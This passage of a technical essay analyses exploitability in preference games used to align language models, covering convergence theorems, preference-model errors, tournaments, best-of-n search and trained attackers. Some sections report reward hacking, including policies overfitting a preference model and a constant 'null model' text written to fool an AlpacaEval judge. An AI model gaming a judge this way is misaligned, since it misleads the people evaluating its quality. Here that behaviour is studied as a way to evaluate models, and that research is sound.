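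The constants can be very large. For Nash-MD, the distance after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.008, that is 125,000/(T + 1), so guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 takes about 12.5 million exact updates. At that distance, by a standard inequality, any attacker's win rate against the learned policy is within about 7 percentage points of its win rate against the equilibrium. By comparison, Munos and colleagues trained their reward-based baseline for 10,000 steps. Training may converge much faster than the theorem guarantees.

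The theorem also assumes exact updates to a table with a separate probability for each response. The language-model version updates a neural network instead, and takes a single gradient step where the theorem assumes the optimisation problem is solved fully.

INPO's results assume that no policy reached during training changes the log-probability of any response by more than some limit B. For exact updates, this follows from the update rule. Training starts at the reference, where every log-ratio log(π(y)/ref(y)) is zero. Each update multiplies the spread between the largest and smallest log-ratios by 1 − ητ and adds at most η, so the spread never exceeds 1/τ and the assumption holds with B = 1/τ. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified the assumption, and their objection still applies to a neural network fitted to a limited number of samples, which follows the update only approximately.

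EGPO's result for the ordinary duality gap is the only one in the table that covers attackers who face no penalty. It uses a reference that gives each of the N possible responses the same probability, so −log ref(y) is always log N. Zhou and colleagues then make the penalty negligible by setting τ to the target gap divided by 4 log N.

That works for a game with a few answers, but the theorem also limits the step size to roughly 1/(2N) for N possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ responses of just ten tokens, so the guarantee would require more than 10⁴⁷ updates. A uniform reference would also produce gibberish. Zhou and colleagues kept an ordinary model as the reference in their language-model experiments, and sampled from the current policy with added randomness where the theory calls for uniform samples.

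Chen and colleagues prove fast convergence without a penalty. They also compare methods by duality gap in test games, with policies stored as tables and as neural networks. Three earlier methods that must solve an inner optimisation problem in each round failed, even after extensive tuning.

Tiapkin and colleagues come closest to real training, since their theorem covers policies with adjustable parameters and noisy comparisons. It requires, among other things, that a policy far from its best response always has a clear direction of improvement. They show that the conditions hold for tables of probabilities and a restricted family of parametrised policies, but they don't show this for large language models. With many prompts, the number of comparisons grows as the inverse fourth power of the target exploitability. Reaching a penalised exploitability of 0.01 would take roughly 100 million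 comparisons, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

### When the preference model is wrong

The game that matters is the one defined by people's preferences, but training usually uses a preference model's estimates of them. Suppose that every estimate is within δ of the true probability. Then for any response y and policy π:

true P(y beats π) ≤ modelled P(y beats π) + δ

If no preference estimate is off by more than δ, the estimated value of the best response is also off by at most δ, so the true exploitability exceeds the modelled exploitability by at most δ. For example, if the modelled exploitability is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, the true exploitability is at most 0.07.

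The bound requires a limit on the error for every pair of responses, not just a small average error. For example, a preference model might predict that an answer E beats every other answer 90% of the time, when people actually prefer each of the others to E 90% of the time. Always answering E is then the equilibrium under the model, with a modelled exploitability of zero but a true exploitability of 0.4. If the reference policy produces E once in a million samples, a test on 10,000 sampled comparisons would probably not include it. Training would still find E eventually if the penalty were weak enough, because the model predicts that E wins.

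Optimisation can therefore systematically favour responses that the preference model overvalues, as *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) points out, so errors do not average out. Munos and colleagues' preference model agreed with human raters on about 78% of test comparisons. That figure does not bound δ, because it describes typical pairs of summaries rather than the ones that training might select.

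Poker programs can fail in a similar way when they overfit to an abstraction, but researchers can then measure how exploitable the programs are by calculating a best response under the real rules, which give the exact payoff of every hand. No such rules exist for human preferences, so researchers can only ask people about particular pairs of responses.

Ye and colleagues' theory covers learning from a fixed set of n comparisons. Their method chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable preference model consistent with the data. This policy's penalised exploitability is at most a constant times √(C/n). The coverage coefficient C measures how much larger the preference model's error can be when the equilibrium policy meets an arbitrary opponent than on the collected data. The theorem assumes that the true preferences are among the candidate models and that the resulting game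 can be solved exactly.

They doubt that C is small for language models. In one published training run, responses became on average more than e²⁵ times as likely as under the starting model. If C were that large, it would take 72 billion comparisons just to bring √(C/n) down to 1. Ye and colleagues also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two related chat models, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it, when using one to collect training data for the other.

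Later theorems have the same weakness. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) bounds the duality gap under true preferences by five times the product of the model's error and a coverage coefficient. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) needs the error to be small only where one player plays the true equilibrium and the other deviates. This condition is milder, but *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls this kind of assumption circular, because checking it requires already knowing the equilibrium.

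One remedy is to collect new comparisons during training. In Ye and colleagues' online method, a second policy proposes the responses the preference model is most uncertain about, and people or another judge compare them with the main policy's responses. With enough comparisons, at least one version of the main policy has a penalised exploitability below any chosen target. Finding the most uncertain responses is impractical for a large network, so their experiments instead use the best of several samples from the main policy. These samples seldom include kinds of responses that the main policy almost never gives.

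*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) constructs a game in which repeated training alone leaves the penalised duality gap above a fixed positive amount, however many rounds the training runs. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) instead builds the uncertainty into the game. The resulting duality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but in a proxy game, so the result depends on how well that game represents what people want.

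### What an opponent means for a language model

The adversary that beat KataGo at Go needed many moves to set its trap, and each move changed the position KataGo had to judge. In a preference game, each player moves only once, writing a complete response to the same prompt without seeing the other's. An attacker therefore cannot lead its opponent into an unfamiliar situation. The game is difficult only because the number of possible responses is enormous.

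The theory also takes the prompts as given, so exploitability in a preference game does not measure how well a model resists a user who words a request to get dangerous instructions. Some researchers have extended the theory to conversations, which are closer to board games because each reply affects what comes next.

A poker program loses money when an opponent exploits it, but a deployed language model usually has no opponent, since a person asks a question and reads only one answer. For such a model, high exploitability means only that people would prefer the answers of some other policy.

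A language model's exploitability can matter to the people who use it. If it is 0.3, some other policy would win 80% of comparisons with the model, so users are missing something most of them would prefer. If it is low, no other policy would beat the model by much, including policies that nobody has built. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) therefore describes a small duality gap as a formal certificate of approximate alignment. The certificate is only as good as the preferences used to calculate it. If the judges like flattery, a flattering policy can have an exploitability of zero.

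Munos and colleagues make a different case for equilibria, based on disagreement between people. In their example, three types of people are almost equally common, and each type has a firm preference about only one pair of answers. Type 1 prefers the second answer to the first, type 2 the first to the third, and type 3 the third to the second. If type 1 is slightly rarer than the others, a policy that maximises a single score always gives the first answer. If type 1 is slightly more common, it always gives the second. The equilibrium gives each answer about a third of the time in both cases, so a slight change in the population barely changes it. Munos and colleagues consider this policy better aligned with the diversity of human preferences.

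It is less clear that each person is better served, because someone who asks once gets a random answer, which may be the one they like least. The large weight on B in the lopsided cycle also guards against an opponent that answers C, but a deployed model may never face such an opponent. Cyclic preferences can leave "optimal" without a clear meaning, so *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a different game, in which the players move one after the other.

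Exploitability can also reflect a lack of ability that no choice of policy could fix. Suppose a prompt asks for a proof that the model cannot find. A correct proof would beat almost anything the model writes, so the model's exploitability on that prompt is close to 0.5, just as every Go program that can lose from a winning position is maximally exploitable. Exploitability is a more useful measure if the attackers are limited to policies that someone could train or sample from. The penalty does this crudely by discouraging answers that the reference policy rarely gives, but it is the same for a brilliant answer as for an equally rare one that merely exploits an error in the preference model.

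## What has been measured on language models

The theorems in the previous section limit how exploitable a policy can be, mostly in the penalised game. Researchers have hardly tried to measure the exploitability of an actual language model. The main papers on preference games calculate it only for small artificial games, if at all, and evaluate their language models by win rates against a few named opponents.

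Recent work has followed this pattern. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the game to more than two players. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) re-implements Direct Nash Optimization, a 2024 method that trains a model on its own responses after a stronger model has rated them.

| Study | Exploitability in the main results | Language model | Judge of its responses |
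|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | None | T5X-L | PaLM 2 Large, and the preference model from training |
| Zhou and colleagues | Small artificial games | Gemma-2-2B | The preference model from training |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | Small artificial games | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-27B |
| Wu and colleagues | None | Gemma-2-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* | None | Three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
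| Tsai and colleagues | None | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | GPT-4o |

As in poker, a win gives a lower bound only on the loser's exploitability. If a judge prefers a new model to a fixed baseline in 57% of comparisons, the baseline's exploitability under that judge is at least 0.07, but the new model's could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

### A tournament of summarisers

Munos and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write summaries, then trained 13 further policies from it. Twelve came from variants of the preference game, and the other was a conventional baseline trained to maximise a reward model's score. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pairing of policies.

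Their results give a lower bound on each policy's exploitability, which we find by looking up the opponent that did best against it. The table gives this bound for five of the 14 policies. The version of Nash-MD shown trained its policy against a mixture with one eighth of the weight on the starting model.

| Policy | Most successful opponent | Opponent's win rate | Exploitability under PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
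| Starting model | Reward-trained baseline | 99.0% | at least 0.49 |
| Trained only to beat the starting model | Reward-trained baseline | 85.2% | at least 0.35 |
| Reward-trained baseline | Nash-MD | 59.8% | at least 0.10 |
| Self-play | Nash-MD | 59.2% | at least 0.09 |
| Nash-MD | Another version of Nash-MD | 47.0% | no positive bound |

Each win rate has a margin of error of up to 2.3 points, and choosing the highest of 13 slightly overstates the true rate. Nash-MD beat every other policy, but none of them had been trained to beat it, so its result resembles KataGo's record before anyone trained an adversary against it. Munos and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration and say they did not tune the methods carefully enough to rank them.

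### Small games and small models

Zhou and colleagues plotted the penalised duality gap in games small enough to store a probability for every response. With exact updates, the gap for their method, EGPO, shrank by a constant factor per step, as they had proved it would. The gradient version of Nash-MD, the version Munos and colleagues used on language models, converged only when the penalty was strong.

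Zhou and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma-2-2B as a preference model and defined its output as the true preference. They trained other copies with EGPO and five rival methods. EGPO's best checkpoints beat the reference policy about 77% of the time, compared with 55% to 73% for the rivals. EGPO won only 51% to 53% against MPO, its closest rival. In this game, exploitability is at least 0.27 for the reference policy and at least 0.24 for the gradient version of Nash-MD, but nobody trained an attacker against EGPO's policy.

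The researchers describe the preferences as non-transitive because MPO beat Nash-MD head to head but did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy. These results fit Elo poorly, but they don't form a cycle, because all six methods and the reference can be ranked so that each beats everything below it. Individual prompts could still have cycles that averaging hides.

Tiapkin and colleagues calculated penalised exploitability for neural-network policies in artificial games that used random matrices in place of prompts. Over 25 runs, their method, Nash Prox, ended with the lowest exploitability. Online DPO, which assumes that preferences follow a consistent score, diverged.

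The same methods ranked differently on Gemma-3-4B. Online DPO beat Online IPO, a method designed for preference games, in 52.8% of comparisons and lost to Nash Prox by only 46.6% to 53.4%, with margins of error of 1.7 points. Preferences between real responses may be close to consistent, in which case Online DPO, which assumes consistency, would perform almost as well as methods that don't. Alternatively, a tournament of four policies may be too small to expose the policies' weaknesses. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Tiapkin and colleagues left out Nash-MD and EGPO because they estimated that each configuration would take on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours.

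Wu and colleagues train a policy against several of its earlier versions at once. They define this multiplayer game's duality gap as the most one player could gain by switching policy while the others keep theirs, but their main results are benchmark scores. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's and the score is adjusted for length, their method scored 57.3%, against 56.1% for INPO, the best two-player method they tested. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, it scored 52.3% against 48.0%. The preferences in this experiment came from a single reward model that scores each response separately. Such a model cannot produce cyclic preferences, so the experiment does not test the multiplayer method on the kind of preference that motivates it. A variant with three reward models reached 59.6% on AlpacaEval.

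Tsai and colleagues raised the length-adjusted score of Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, and that of Mistral 7B from 6.8% to 18.4%. Since both models still lose to GPT-4o, these are among the few published results that put a lower bound on the exploitability of a finished policy. If the adjusted scores are treated as plain win rates, exploitability is at least about 0.05 for the tuned Llama model and 0.32 for the tuned Mistral model. However, GPT-4o judged its own answers, and much of the gap probably reflects ability that preference training would not supply.

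### Picking the best of n samples

The simplest way to look for a better opponent is to draw n responses to each prompt from the reference policy, estimate how often each beats the policy under test, and keep the best. This procedure is itself a policy, so its win rate against the tested policy, minus one half, is a lower bound on exploitability.

The researcher has to measure the chosen response's win rate on fresh samples from the policy under test. If all 64 candidates are exactly as good as the policy, and each is compared with 16 of the policy's responses, with one vote per comparison, the highest-scoring candidate will win about 78% of its votes on average by luck alone. Reusing those votes would give an exploitability of 0.28 when the true value is zero. Against new samples, the chosen response would win half the time. Even with new samples, rounding negative results up to zero on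 each prompt would bring back some of the bias.

Fresh samples remove the false positives but do nothing for weaknesses that the search misses. Suppose that for every prompt there is a response that beats the policy 90% of the time, and that the reference policy gives it once in 10,000 samples. All its other responses win about half the time. The true exploitability is at least 0.4. The chance that 64 samples include the winning response is

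1 − 0.9999⁶⁴ ≈ 0.0064

or about 0.6%. The average estimate is therefore 0.0064 × 0.4, or less than 0.003. In a test on 1,000 prompts, about six searches would succeed, and with one final comparison per prompt they would disappear in a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. A 95% chance of finding the response on a given prompt takes about 30,000 samples.

The samples can come from any source, including a stronger model or policies trained by other methods. Adding them can only improve the search, and the bound stays valid.

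*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* uses sampling to build a policy rather than to test one. For each prompt, it draws 64 responses, uses a preference model to compare every pair, and plays an equilibrium of the game among them. None of the 64 can exploit the resulting policy under that preference model. A response outside the sample may beat it easily, and the paper acknowledges that the method cannot recover good responses that the base model almost never gives.

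If some response appears once in 10,000 samples, the coverage coefficient from the previous section is at least 10,000. The guaranteed bound on the duality gap has a factor of three for this version of the method, instead of five. Since the gap can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only when it is below 1, which would require the preference model's typical error to be under 1/30,000. The method would also need about 440,000 samples per prompt.

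### Using the log-average formula

The previous section derived a formula for penalised exploitability, τ log Z + τ × KL(π, ref) − 1/2. Z is the average of e^(P(y)/τ) over responses from the reference policy, where P(y) is the probability that y beats the policy under test. The whole formula can be estimated from samples, without training an attacker.

Suppose the policy under test in the example above is the reference policy, so the KL term is zero. The table compares the true penalised exploitability with the estimate that 64 samples would give.

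| Penalty strength τ | True value | Estimate if the rare response is missing (99.4% of the time) | Estimate if it appears once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.36 |

With the stronger penalty, the estimate is usually close to the true value, but that value is of little use because the penalty makes a response that wins 90% of the time count for almost nothing. With the weaker penalty, the true value does reflect the weakness, but a set of 64 samples almost always lacks the winning response. When a set does include that response, it is overrepresented, so the estimate is too high. The estimate is therefore not a reliable lower bound, unlike the win rate of a real attacker on fresh samples.

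At τ = 0.01, overestimating a response's win rate P(y) by five percentage points also multiplies its contribution to Z by e⁵, or about 148. The largest terms dominate the average, and they will often be the ones whose win rates the researcher has overestimated.

### Training an attacker

A trained attacker can find winning responses that are too rare to find by sampling on a single prompt. As in Go, the researcher trains a second model against a frozen copy of the policy under test, and the preference model determines which response wins. If winning responses appear once in 10,000 samples, a training run that draws a million responses will include about 100 of them. If these share a feature, such as a style or a kind of argument, the attacker can learn to produce it on every prompt. Training helps much less if each prompt has its own unrelated winning response.

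A brief search found no study that trains such a best response against a finished language model under a fixed preference model. The closest case is a policy that Munos and colleagues trained solely to beat their starting model. After it had trained for 10,000 steps, PaLM 2 preferred its summaries to the starting model's 94.3% of the time. This was the lowest rate among the 13 trained policies, and the reward-trained baseline reached 99.0%.

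Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", meaning that the policy overfitted to the preference model and to this one opponent. Judging by their other table of results, training more likely stopped well short of a best response. That table uses the preference model from training and includes the penalty, so it measures exactly what the policy was trained to maximise. The policy scored 93.3% there, again the lowest of the 13, while the version of Nash-MD in the table above scored 98.6%. Overfitting to the preference model should have raised the policy's score.

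The dedicated attacker's shortfall hardly matters here because the target is so weak that 94.3% already implies an exploitability of at least 0.44. Against a strong policy, an attacker with a similar shortfall could fail to find any weakness. Researchers should therefore try several attackers, including policies trained for other purposes, because one of those did better here than the dedicated attacker.

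Attackers have succeeded against much larger language models in a game where players can cooperate or take advantage of each other. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B in this game, called Trust-and-Split. Qwen's reward rose throughout training while GPT-OSS's fell. An attacker also learned to exploit GPT-5 nano. Both targets ran with low reasoning effort.

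A third attacker faced a model trained with Advantage Alignment to reward cooperation and retaliate against exploitation. The attacker learned to cooperate, because no other strategy earned a higher reward. These games are not zero-sum, so the rewards do not translate into exploitability as defined here. The results do show that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn to take advantage of one many times its size. Because the rules of the game fix the rewards, the smaller model cannot have done this by fooling a judge.

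### Beating the policy or fooling the judge

In a preference game, an attacker can win by writing better responses or by finding responses that the preference model overrates. Both count equally towards exploitability under the preference model, but only better responses count under people's preferences.

Stronger optimisation tends to find more of the reward model's errors. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* cites several studies of best-of-n sampling in which, as n grows, the reward model's score for the chosen response keeps rising but the response's real quality can fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. One proposed remedy is to lower a response's score when the model is uncertain about its quality.

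The paper's own experiments show no such decline. On a summarisation task, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a separate judge, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with one sample to 73.5% with 64. It rose by 23 to 25 points on two other datasets. Each test used only 100 prompts, but the gains are large. However, choosing among 64 samples is only mild optimisation, since it can make a response at most 64 times as likely as before. Training can increase a response's likelihood far more, as the e²⁵-fold average increase in the previous section shows.

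A better method of using the preference model cannot entirely remove the exploitability caused by the model's errors. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* constructs cases in which the model slightly favours one answer, but the true preference could go either way within the model's margin of error. Any method then risks picking the wrong answer, which leaves a duality gap proportional to the model's error.

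Automatic judges can fail much more badly than this. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Zheng and colleagues that a "null model", which ignores the prompt and always returns the same text, scored 86.5% on the length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval 2.0 when that text was written to mislead the judge. GPT-5 scored 72.8% on the same benchmark when Wu and colleagues tested it with a different judge. If the judge's verdicts defined the game, the baseline's exploitability would be about 0.37 or more, even though no one who had asked a question would prefer the constant text to a real answer.

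Adjusting for length did not prevent this, because it corrects only for judges' preference for long answers. Later papers have kept the benchmark but changed how they use it. Wu and colleagues replaced its usual judge, GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-5-mini because they considered the old one outdated. Tsai and colleagues consider the finding when interpreting their own scores. A newer judge may well reject that text, but researchers would have to attack the new judge to learn whether some other text would work.

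Ordinary training can also benefit from a judge's bias without anyone intending it. In another study that Tsai and colleagues cite, judges favoured models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. The bias averaged about 24% when the judge had generated the data, and 3% to 9% when the judge and the generator belonged to the same family. In Tsai and colleagues' main runs, GPT-4o both rated the training responses and judged the results. When open-weight models rated the responses instead, the Llama model kept 62% of its gain and the Mistral model 82%. Bias might explain some of the lost gain, but so might the lower quality of the replacement ratings.

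### Rescoring an attack

To find out whether an attacker's wins reflect human preferences or errors in the preference model, researchers can freeze the attacker, draw new pairs of responses, and have people or independent judges compare them. Suppose the attacker wins 800 of 1,000 comparisons under the preference model, which puts the policy's exploitability in that game at about 0.3. People then compare the same 1,000 pairs and prefer the attacker's response in 560. With a margin of error of about three percentage points, the policy's exploitability under human preferences is at least 0.03, and most of the attacker's apparent advantage came from the preference model's errors.

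People need to see the pairs the attacker lost as well as those it won. Suppose the 560 consist of 500 of its 800 wins and 60 of its 200 losses. Someone who rescored only the wins would find that people upheld 62.5% of them and could mistake this for the attacker's win rate.

If people had preferred the attacker in only 450 pairs, the attack would give no positive bound on exploitability under human preferences. It would still have exposed a serious fault in the preference model, which could also have distorted the policy's training. The human result would not show that the policy is hard to beat, because when an attacker can earn reward by exploiting the preference model's errors, training does little to make it find better answers.

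Munos and colleagues in effect rescored their policies by comparing all of them under both the preference model from training and PaLM 2. Under the training model, with the penalty included, self-play beat the reward-trained baseline by 74.1% to 25.9%. Under PaLM 2, it won 48.9%, which is a tie within the margin of error. Nash-MD still beat the same baseline under PaLM 2, but its win rate fell from 76.9% to 59.8%.

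The penalty may account for part of the drop. With τ = 0.008, it could produce the whole change for self-play if the baseline's KL divergence from the starting model were about 31 higher than self-play's. Comparing win rates without the penalty under both judges would be a cleaner test.

The second judge also has to be independent of the first. Tiapkin and colleagues used a larger judge than the one in training, but both judges and the policy are Gemma models. In its main results, *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* pairs a Llama-based preference model with a DeepSeek judge. Each comparison is judged twice, with the order of the answers reversed, and counts as a win only if the two verdicts agree. Even unrelated judges can both favor long or confident answers, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a sample of human comparisons. A thousand human comparisons give a margin of error of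 about three percentage points.
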